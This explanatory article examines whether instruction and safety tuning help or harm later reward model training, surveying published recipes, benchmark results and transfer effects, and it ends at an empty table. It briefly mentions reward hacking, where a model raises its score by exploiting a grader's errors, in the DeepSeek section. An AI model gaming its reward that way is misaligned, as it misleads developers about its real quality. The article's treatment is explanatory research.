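# Do instruction tuning and safety tuning help or harm later reward model training?

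## How a language model is turned into a grader

A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers by how good people would judge them to be. Developers use the scores to train other models by reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several answers, and to filter training data. The retraining uses comparisons, each consisting of a request, two answers, and a record of which answer a person (or another language model standing in for one) preferred.

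A reward model can be built from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or from a finished assistant, which has also learned to follow instructions, please raters and refuse harmful requests. Training them on the same comparisons produces different graders. The assistant has already been trained on many requests with good answers, which should help it tell good answers from bad. But its training also encouraged certain habits, and it may be a poor judge of those habits in other models' answers.

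### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a tuned model answers that it is Paris.

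Instruction tuning (SFT) keeps the training loss used in pretraining but applies it to example requests with good answers, so it favours the next token of one particular good answer. Preference tuning works on whole answers and favours whichever one raters liked better. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for the raters and scores the answers the assistant produces during training. DPO skips the reward model, and the developer trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers that raters have compared. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. RLVR then favours answers that pass a program's check, such as a correct result in mathematics.

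Developers teach models to refuse during instruction tuning, by including refusals among the example answers, and again during preference tuning, by including them among the preferred answers. Because refusal training is not a separate stage, comparing the checkpoints before and after either stage does not separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of everything else in that stage.

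The sequence goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 prompts for supervised tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, runs from supervised tuning through DPO to RLVR. The institute released the checkpoint from the end of each stage, which makes Tülu 3 unusually useful for this question. The order has since become less settled. DeepSeek R1 went back to supervised tuning after a long run of RLVR, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialists before merging their skills into one model. For such models, "one stage earlier" may not refer to a single checkpoint.

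### The reward head and its loss

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model into two parts. The backbone turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. The output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token.

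To make a reward model, the developer takes a checkpoint, removes the output layer and puts a reward head in its place. The head is a single list of weights, *u*, as long as the hidden representation, *h*. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the score is the weighted sum of the representation:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

*h* is usually the representation at the last token, by which point the backbone has processed the whole request and answer. The head starts untrained, so any effect of the earlier stages reaches the grader through the backbone. Training then adjusts the backbone and the head together.

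Each training step takes one comparison, or a batch of them. The two answers pass through the model separately and each receives a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that the first answer is preferred. If the rater did prefer it, the loss is 0.37; if the rater preferred the second answer, the loss is 1.17. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer (0.31 in the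 first case and 0.69 in the second), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently change it very little.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

This retraining is short and adjusts the model in small steps. Lambert reports that most practitioners go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass sometimes helped. Malik and colleagues tried learning rates (the size of each adjustment) between 0.000001 and 0.00002, whereas Lambert gives a peak of 0.0003 for the pretraining of OLMo 2, another open model. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different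 models, but it suggests why a grader might keep much of what its starting checkpoint had learned. Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from post-training "appear to carry over" to the reward model.

Some of a base model's disadvantage could also come from unfamiliar formatting rather than a weaker ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers wrap each turn of a conversation in special markers that show who is speaking. A model normally learns these markers during instruction tuning, so a base model may see them for the first time in reward training.

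### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge keeps its output layer. The developer gives it grading instructions, a request and two answers, and it writes a verdict such as "A" or "B", often after some reasoning. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward as the log-probability of the verdict token. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant for reinforcement learning, which compares each new answer with a reference answer and uses the probability that the new one wins as the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes these probability-based judges from critique-based ones, which output written feedback.

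*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts graders into three families: off-the-shelf language models with a grading prompt, scalar reward models (those with a reward head), and generative models trained to judge. Off-the-shelf judges depend most directly on earlier tuning, because they get no reward training after it. Instruction tuning determines whether they follow the grading instructions at all, and preference tuning and refusal training shape the words and probabilities that produce their verdicts. The filters around a commercial model can also interfere. When Malik and colleagues tested such models as judges, they noted that safety filters may have blocked some of the items about harmful requests.

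Wang and colleagues count the dependence as an advantage. They overstate the case when they argue that scalar reward models fail to exploit instruction tuning, because a scalar model discards the tuned output layer but its backbone still carries the tuning. Both of their own experimental graders started from an instruction-tuned Llama model. A scalar model does lose the ability to reason in words before it scores.

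Any language model can also serve as a grader without a head or a verdict. Its implicit reward for an answer is

β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training began, and β is a fixed constant. DPO trains exactly this quantity. Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with reward heads, using the same starting models, data and loss. The implicit version tended to do worse on answers that had been paraphrased or translated, because it relied more on the particular tokens in an answer. It did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A fair test of starting checkpoints therefore has to hold the way of reading out the score constant, since that choice alone can change the result.

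### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the evidence on starting checkpoints consists of scores on two benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, RewardBench. Each of its 2,985 items has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and the grader succeeds if it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. In the original release, the overall score also included several older preference datasets, at half weight.

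RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, most built on real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Section | Items | What marks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | More thorough and correct, usually by a clear margin |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | Meets the actual request, often against a polished answer to a slightly different one |
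| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or working code, against a version with an error |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | No factual errors |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | Correct result |
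| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | Refuses where the other three comply |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | Stays on the question |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | Any of several equally valid answers |

The Safety section of RewardBench penalises a grader that always prefers refusals, but the Safety section of RewardBench 2 does not, which matters for any study of refusal training. In RewardBench, the refusal is the correct choice in 490 of the 740 pairs and the answer is correct in the other 250, so such a grader would score about 66%. In RewardBench 2, every Safety item pairs one refusal with three compliant answers, so the same grader would lose no points, and a high score cannot show that a grader can tell when a refusal is uncalled for.

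Ties items have many right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends on both whether every right answer outranks every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. No other part of either benchmark uses the size of the gaps between scores.

RewardBench 2's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores, so the 102 Ties items together count as much as the 495 Focus items. A few items in a small domain can move the average by half a point, so differences of that size between checkpoints mean little.

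### What counts as help or harm

Earlier tuning can affect a grader's accuracy, calibration and bias differently, helping one while harming another. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Calibration is how closely the grader's predicted probabilities match how often its preferred answer is actually better. If a developer doubled every score in the example above, the gap would grow from 0.8 to 1.6 and the predicted probability from 69% to 83%, but the ranking and the accuracy would not change. Bias is systematic error in one direction, for instance towards flattery, refusals or the phrasing of a particular model family. Bias can grow while accuracy rises if the test contains few items that would expose it.

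Finally, graders can differ in their value as a training signal, which is how good another model becomes when it learns from their scores. Accuracy doesn't always predict this either. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar grader and a generative grader from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. The generative grader ranked answers much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two graders were used to train another model.

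"Harm" also needs a point of comparison, and the literature uses two. If a tuned checkpoint yields a worse grader than the base model would have, the tuning as a whole did harm. A worse grader than the previous checkpoint would have yielded shows only that the latest stage did harm. People often confuse the two, and "negative transfer" can refer to either. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports RewardBench scores of 72.9 for a grader trained from a base model, 84.2 after SFT, 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after RLVR. The paper describes the later stages as having a negative effect, which is right relative to SFT, but the grader from the final checkpoint still scored 7.3 points higher than the one from the base model.

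Which comparison matters depends on the checkpoints a developer can get. Many companies release only a base model and a finished assistant, and for someone choosing between those two, how much the assistant has lost since SFT doesn't matter. A team that trained its own assistant has every intermediate checkpoint, and according to Ahrabian and colleagues' figures, it would do better to start from the SFT model than from the base model or the finished assistant.

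## Which checkpoints developers have started from

Developers have built strong reward models from base models, SFT checkpoints and finished assistants. They usually name the starting checkpoint in their technical reports but rarely compare it with an alternative, so the reports are better evidence of what developers believed or found convenient than of what works best. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still describes best practices for training reward models as "not strongly established".

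### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2020 to 2022

The custom of starting from an SFT model goes back to OpenAI's research on summarisation. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI tuned language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It then turned a tuned model into a reward model by training it on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Ahrabian and colleagues cite this work when they describe an SFT start as the traditional choice. But the tuned model had learned only summarisation, the same task the reward model would score, so it is a weak precedent for starting from a general assistant tuned on many tasks.

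Starting the reward model from an SFT model also suited the reinforcement learning that followed. OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm that needs a value function, which is a second network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. It initialized the value function with the reward model's weights and kept the reward model, the value function and the model being trained at the same size. OpenAI could therefore derive all three from one supervised model.

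Ouyang and colleagues report in their main text that the InstructGPT reward model started from the SFT model. But according to an appendix, the final 6-billion-parameter version started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned on nine public datasets of language tasks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The team chose this model "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when it started from untuned GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

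This is a rare direct comparison between a base start and an SFT start, and it is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap that Ahrabian and colleagues found. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures and don't specify whether the graders were similar in accuracy or in the quality of the models trained with them. The amount of training at each stage may explain some of the disagreement. InstructGPT's supervised stage was small, so its SFT model probably differed less from GPT-3 than a modern assistant differs from its base model. Its reward training was much larger, because labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on a far smaller dataset, so the starting checkpoint could have more effect on the result.

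Anthropic skipped instruction tuning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven preference models (their term for reward models), ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started each one from a pretrained language model and first trained it on other comparison data, a stage called "preference model pretraining" that Anthropic had introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They then trained it on crowdworkers' judgments of which answers were more helpful or more harmful. The extra stage gave these models a head start over a plain base model in grading answers, but did not train them to be assistants.

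Bai and colleagues did prepare the assistant itself a little before reinforcement learning, using context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained an example conversation with a good assistant. They considered this closer to prompting than to supervised tuning, and regarded only collecting human feedback, preference modelling and RLHF as essential. Their preference models chose the better answer in 86% of the items on an Anthropic test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, above the 75% average that other researchers had reported for people. Evidently, a preference model could perform well without instruction tuning. In its three most confident errors, the largest model scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

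### Meta and DeepSeek

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both starting from "pretrained chat model checkpoints". It chose these checkpoints so that the reward models would have the same knowledge as the chat model. If the chat model stated something that a reward model had not learned, the reward model could score only how plausible it sounded, and reinforcement learning might then encourage plausible falsehoods.

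This is a good argument for building the reward model and the chat model from the same family, but a weaker one for starting from a tuned model. A chat model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, as Meta acknowledges in its explanation, so the base model underneath Llama 2-Chat would have matched that knowledge nearly as well. In its account of its reward modelling, Meta doesn't compare this approach with starting from a base model. It also doesn't specify how much tuning the "chat model checkpoints" had received. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, and the phrase could refer to one of those or to an SFT model.

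*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, a year later, Meta instead started its reward model from the pretrained checkpoint. The paper's section on reward modelling gives no reason for this choice. It does explain that Meta dropped a loss term that had required wider score gaps for clearer preferences, because the term helped less as the dataset grew. The training data changed too. Annotators now edited some of the preferred answers to improve them, so some rankings had three answers instead of two. Because Meta made all these changes together, we cannot tell from Llama 3's quality whether starting from the pretrained checkpoint was an improvement.

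The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained from the model's SFT checkpoints, which had already seen 1.5 million instruction examples. DeepSeek used rules and test cases to grade questions with checkable answers, and used the reward model for the rest. The preference data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

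DeepSeek-V3 also judged its own answers to open-ended questions by voting among several of its verdicts, without a separate reward model. On RewardBench, it scored 87.0 with a single verdict and 89.6 with a majority vote of six. The best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same comparison scored 86.7 and 88.7 with single verdicts. A finished assistant can therefore be a competitive judge. But DeepSeek compared the model only with other companies' finished assistants, so the scores don't show how much preference tuning added to the judging ability the model already had after SFT.

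### Open reward models in 2024

For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA added a reward head to two base models, Llama 3 70B and its own Nemotron-4 340B. The head gave each answer five ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The Nemotron model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest score on the leaderboard in June 2024, and the Llama model scored 88.8.

In October 2024, Liu, Zeng and colleagues built the reward models in *Skywork-Reward* from two finished assistants, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, which they called "existing aligned models". They trained each on about 80,000 comparisons, going through the data twice. On RewardBench, the Llama version scored 92.5 and the Gemma version 93.8.

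The choice of training comparisons was enough to reverse the ranking between Skywork's 27-billion-parameter grader and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter one. When the Skywork team trained the same Gemma assistant on an older collection of about 700,000 comparisons, it scored 88.1, below NVIDIA's base-model grader. The smaller model's win therefore does not show that assistant tuning made the difference. Liu and colleagues tested eight loss functions and several datasets, but they did not train a grader from the base version of either model.

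RewardBench's maintainers warned the team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. After the team removed those prompts and retrained the models, their scores rose slightly, to 93.1 and 94.3, so the overlap does not seem to explain the models' success.

Skywork's choice of Llama was typical. Ahrabian and colleagues found that about half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Yet replacing Llama with the best model of similar size, often from the Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 families, improved the resulting grader by 3% to 14%. All 40 models in that comparison were chat models, so it tested the choice of family but not whether starting from a tuned model helps.

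Model names make these counts harder to interpret. A figure for Llama 3 as a whole does not separate base models from instruction-tuned models, and many papers use "base model" for whatever checkpoint reward training starts from. Liu and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the names of the base models, in one results table and mention only in the caption that they used the instruction-tuned versions.

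### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

More recent recipes have mostly started from models already tuned as assistants. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used Instruct models from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The number of comparisons had grown from 80,000 to 26 million. The whole series was trained on the same curated data, so the two model families can be compared. In one set of results, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.5 and the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 76.2. The families differ in both pretraining and later tuning, so the gap cannot be attributed to either.

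NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is unusual in reporting tests of the starting checkpoint. NVIDIA trained scalar reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In its comparisons, that series was a better starting point than Qwen3 reasoning models and slightly better than a model with extra preference pretraining.

Yet for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA started from a Qwen3 reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. The two decisions are compatible because the new grader is a generative judge, which, unlike a scalar reward model, can reason in words before it grades. It gives each of two answers a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA trained the model further as a judge, and said it chose this starting model because it was following the recipe for an earlier model, Nano-v3.

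*SemOPT* (2026) trained a reward model to catch errors in programs that express practical planning problems as mathematical optimisation. It started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and used 8,254 pairs of good and bad solutions. The paper lists the starting model under "Base Model" in a table of training settings and gives no reason for choosing it.

| Recipe | Year | Starting checkpoint | Tuning before reward training |
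|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | OpenAI models of 1.3B and 6.7B | SFT on summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-3 6B | Public language tasks |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Anthropic models up to 52B | Preference pretraining only |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Llama 2 chat checkpoints | SFT, possibly RLHF |
| *HelpSteer2* | 2024 | Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | None |
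| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | Llama 3 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it | Full assistant tuning |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 SFT checkpoints | SFT |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct, Qwen3 | Full assistant tuning |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Full assistant tuning |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 2026 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Full tuning, including reasoning |
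| *SemOPT* | 2026 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Full assistant tuning |

### Why popularity is weak evidence

Nine of these twelve recipes started from a model with some supervised tuning, but this does not show that tuning helps, because the recipes also differ in model size, training data, loss function and type of grader. Any of these can matter as much as the checkpoint. In the *HelpSteer2* experiments, NVIDIA trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on four datasets, and the best resulting model beat the other three by more than 9.7 points. Meta's two Llama 2 reward models both started from chat checkpoints but were trained on different mixtures of data. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 72.0% of the time and the safety model 55.4%.

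Failures also tend to go unpublished. A team that tries a base model, gets a poor grader and switches to an assistant will usually report only the assistant. A team that switches the other way will usually report only the base model, so the missing results could favour either side. Teams also reuse earlier recipes, so a choice made for convenience can become standard practice without anyone testing it again. Ouyang and colleagues followed the earlier summarisation work, and NVIDIA took over its 2026 judge from a previous project.

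Convenience alone could explain much of the preference for tuned models. Developers usually have an SFT model before they have any comparisons to train on, and that model often writes the answers that people compare. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised models. Developers outside the large companies can download a finished assistant that already handles the conversation format and use standard software to attach a reward head.

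A starting checkpoint that worked well for one team may not suit another. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model and adapt it to their own training, instead of using the model itself. A team with its own assistant would then have to choose a new starting checkpoint, from a lineage that the original developers may never have tried.

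## What research on sequential training predicts

Research on sequential training, in which a model learns one task and then another, gives reasons to expect both help and harm from earlier tuning. Most of it measures how well models answer questions or classify images. Only a few experiments involve grading, so applying most of the predictions below to reward models requires an extra inference.

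### Four effects of earlier training

Positive transfer occurs when earlier learning makes a later task easier. An assistant that has trained on many good answers may need fewer comparisons before it can recognise one. Earlier learning can also make a later task harder, which is called negative transfer. For example, the assistant may have learned to favour long, polished answers, while the raters who made the new comparisons prefer short ones.

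Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during later training. Instruction or safety tuning may erase something the base model learned, such as facts the reward model needs to spot errors, and reward training may then erase part of what the model learned during tuning. Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn anything new.

These effects should respond differently to more data, so a developer could distinguish some of them by training graders from two checkpoints on increasing numbers of comparisons. The predictions in the table are derived from the definitions, not from measurements.

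| Effect | Sign in a reward model | Likely change with more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Positive transfer | The tuned checkpoint gives a better grader than the base model | The lead shrinks |
| Negative transfer | Errors where the new raters disagree with the earlier training | The errors shrink if the comparisons cover them |
| Forgetting during tuning | Errors in subjects that the tuning neglected | Little change unless the comparisons cover those subjects |
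| Loss of plasticity | Slow learning in every subject | The gap persists or grows |

### The reward implied by preference tuning

RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

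π_tuned(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = c(x) + β ln [ π_tuned(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

This is the implicit reward that DPO trains, plus a term, c(x), that is the same for every answer to a given request. Anyone with both models can therefore recover, up to c(x), a reward that would explain the tuning.

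Suppose a request has only two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant answer, and tuning raises the probability of the refusal from 20% to 60%, so the probability of the compliant answer falls from 80% to 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 3, or 1.10, for the refusal and ln 0.5, or −0.69, for the compliant answer. The refusal's implicit reward is therefore higher by 1.79β, since c(x) cancels out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means an 86% preference for the refusal if β is 1, but 54% if β is 0.1. The same change in behaviour can therefore reflect a strong or weak preference, depending on how heavily the developer penalised drift. If the reference model had already refused 60% of the time, the gap would be zero, because it depends only on what tuning changed.

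*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that under mild conditions the formula applies to any two models, even two from different companies. An implicit reward describes the difference between the two models, and its existence doesn't show that either is a good grader.

The raw ratio also exaggerates changes in very rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, six times that of the refusal, although neither model is likely to produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The refusal then scores 0.44 and the rare token about 0.000003. They tested this measure by using supervised tuning to make a small Gemma model favour ten words associated with authority. The weighted score recovered those words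 better than any alternative they tried.

A new reward head does not simply read out the implicit reward. Calculating that reward requires probabilities from both the starting checkpoint and a second model. It also requires the discarded output layer and a term for every token in the answer, not just the last. The head also starts untrained, so its first scores for refusals and compliant answers are arbitrary.

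Tuning may still leave the backbone with representations that clearly separate refusals from compliant answers. The preference comparisons then determine which kind the reward head scores higher. If so, a reward model built from a tuned checkpoint should quickly learn to favor either kind. Any preference left over from the earlier tuning should persist mainly where the comparisons contain few refusals.

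The last layer may not be the best place to look for such information. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL Instruct models, which process images as well as text. The best layer was four below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Ordinary reward training can partly make up for this, because it adjusts the backbone and can bring useful information up to the last layer. But it needs comparison data to do so, and when that data is scarce, it may be unable to use some of what the earlier tuning taught.

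### How quickly new data outweighs the starting weights

A toy model shows why the number of comparisons should matter so much. Take a single weight that starts at w_start, and let w_data be the value that would fit the comparisons best. Suppose that training minimises

n(w − w_data)² + λ(w − w_start)²

where n is the number of comparisons and λ is the strength of the pull towards the starting value. The minimum lies at

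w = (n·w_data + λ·w_start) / (n + λ)

The starting value makes up λ/(n + λ) of the result, where n is the number of comparisons. If λ is 1,000, the starting value's share is 50% at 1,000 comparisons, 10% at 9,000 and 1% at 99,000.

This is an illustration, and the value of 1,000 is arbitrary, chosen to give round numbers. The model treats each weight separately and assumes that every comparison is equally informative about that weight and that training continues to the minimum. Real reward training seldom includes an explicit pull towards the starting weights, but small adjustments and a single pass through the data have a similar effect.

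The least realistic assumption is that every comparison informs every weight. If only 100 of 99,000 comparisons involve refusals, n is 100 for a weight that affects only how refusals are scored, and its starting value still counts for 91%. A large dataset can therefore overwrite most of the starting checkpoint but barely change some of its behaviors.

The toy model fits InstructGPT's finding that different starting models gave similar results. Ouyang and colleagues had at least 198,000 comparisons, six or more from each prompt, so with λ at 1,000, the starting weights would count for about 0.5%. The true figure would be somewhat higher because comparisons from the same prompt overlap. But the toy model overstates how much of the starting model's influence data can erase. Christian and colleagues found that some differences in values between model families narrowed with more comparisons, while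 others remained after 100,000.

### Evidence that earlier stages help

Anthropic's preference model pretraining comes closest to a direct test, because the later task was grading. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes how the team took language models trained only to predict text and trained them to pick the better of two texts from public websites. The data included 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, where users' votes determined which was better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where the better text was the version after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism. The team then trained the models on small sets of comparisons for particular tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries.

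With 500 comparisons in the final step, the extra stage significantly improved models larger than about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, but less, as positive transfer predicts.

The same experiments also produced negative transfer. Anthropic compared two ways of training on the website data. In one, the model ranked two texts against each other. In the other, each text was labeled "GOOD" or "BAD" and the model judged whether the label was right. Models trained on labels were later more accurate than those trained on rankings, by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. Anthropic suspected that a model with a firm ranking has to undo it when the new task requires a different order.

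To check this, the team put 676 made-up symbols in a random order and trained models on scrambled versions of that order before teaching them the original. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed to learn the true order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, they did worse than a model with no earlier training. A preference-tuned assistant has also learned one group's ranking, so a developer whose raters want something quite different might run into the same problem.

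The training loss also mattered. Models that spent the extra stage learning only to tell better text from worse did better at first in the final step, but with more comparisons they fell behind models that had skipped that stage. Models that also learned to predict the better text word by word did consistently better than those that had skipped it. Anthropic's explanation is that training only on comparisons encourages shortcuts, such as judging text by its length.

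Training a model to predict only the better text, without any comparisons, worked about as well as skipping the stage. This was the closest these experiments came to SFT, and the result doesn't support the idea that imitating good answers prepares a model to grade them. However, the text came from website posts, which are much like ordinary pretraining data, so the result is only weak evidence about instruction tuning on carefully written answers.

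*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated preference pretraining on a larger scale, training Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human comparisons. Preference pretraining on the Stack Exchange pairs improved performance by more than 5% on many parts of the benchmarks, and by more than 10% on some when human comparisons were scarce.

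Benefits also appeared with 800,000 comparisons, where the starting weights would have almost no influence under the toy model. Either the pull is much stronger than λ = 1,000 implies, or the model learned something from the forum data that the human comparisons did not cover. Models learned something fairly general from the forum data. In a smaller trial, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained one model only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board, and it scored 83.3 on RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for a model trained on the whole site.

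Neither project tested starting from a finished assistant instead. In NVIDIA's comparison for *Nemotron-Cascade*, starting from the assistant worked slightly better, which suggests that a general assistant may already have most of what preference pretraining provides.

The main evidence on instruction tuning comes from tasks other than reward modelling. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues compared Google's T5 language model with Flan-T5, a version Google had tuned on instructions for a wide range of tasks. When they trained both on a single new task, Flan-T5 learned faster and performed better in the end. They concluded that instruction-tuned models are more efficient starting points for further training. This is encouraging for reward modelling because a reward model also learns a single narrow task, but the experiments did not include learning from raters' preferences.

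A later comparison found a smaller advantage. *Intern-S1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested whether to build a scientific model on a base model or an instruction-tuned one. The team fine-tuned a small model of each kind, either directly or after more pretraining. The instruction-tuned model did better only on coding. The team guessed that the original developers had taught the model new coding skills during tuning, but in other subjects had mostly brought out abilities the base model already had.

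If the same holds for grading, starting from a tuned model should help most when the answers call for skills the base model lacks, and make little difference elsewhere. But *Intern-S1* tested how well the models answered questions, not how well they graded answers. A model can have an ability that rarely appears in its answers, and reward model training might bring out that ability in a base model just as well as instruction tuning does.

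The Intern-S1 team also worried that tuned models give less varied answers, which would leave reinforcement learning with less to explore. It measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, and found 0.19 when starting from the base model and 0.15 when starting from the instruction-tuned one. The team thought that adjusting the training settings could often handle a difference of this size. The difference matters even less for a reward model, which is trained on answers that already exist.

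### How a new head can damage old features

Adding an untrained head can itself erase some of what a checkpoint has learned. For a pair in which the model gives the chosen answer a probability of p, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to that answer's representation is

−(1 − p) · u

where u is the head's list of weights. At the start u is random, so the first training steps push the backbone's representations in an arbitrary direction.

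*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network. Training changes how the network represents inputs like those in the training data, but not how it represents inputs in unrelated directions. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed representations and no longer fits the unchanged ones, so the network does well on familiar inputs but badly on unfamiliar ones.

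They found the same pattern in image classifiers. On average across ten datasets, training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and 59% on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 83% and 66% for training only the head. Training the head first and then the whole network avoided most of the damage, scoring 10 points higher on unfamiliar images than training everything at once. The harm depended on the pretrained network having good features. With a weaker pretrained network, or test images close to the training images, training everything could be better on unfamiliar images too.

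In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in reward models. They started from gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained either a new head alone or the head and the backbone together. They also tried a remedy that keeps the old output layer alongside the new head and continues to train it to produce the preferred answers. The table gives accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data.

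| Comparisons | Head only | Head and backbone | Head and backbone, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
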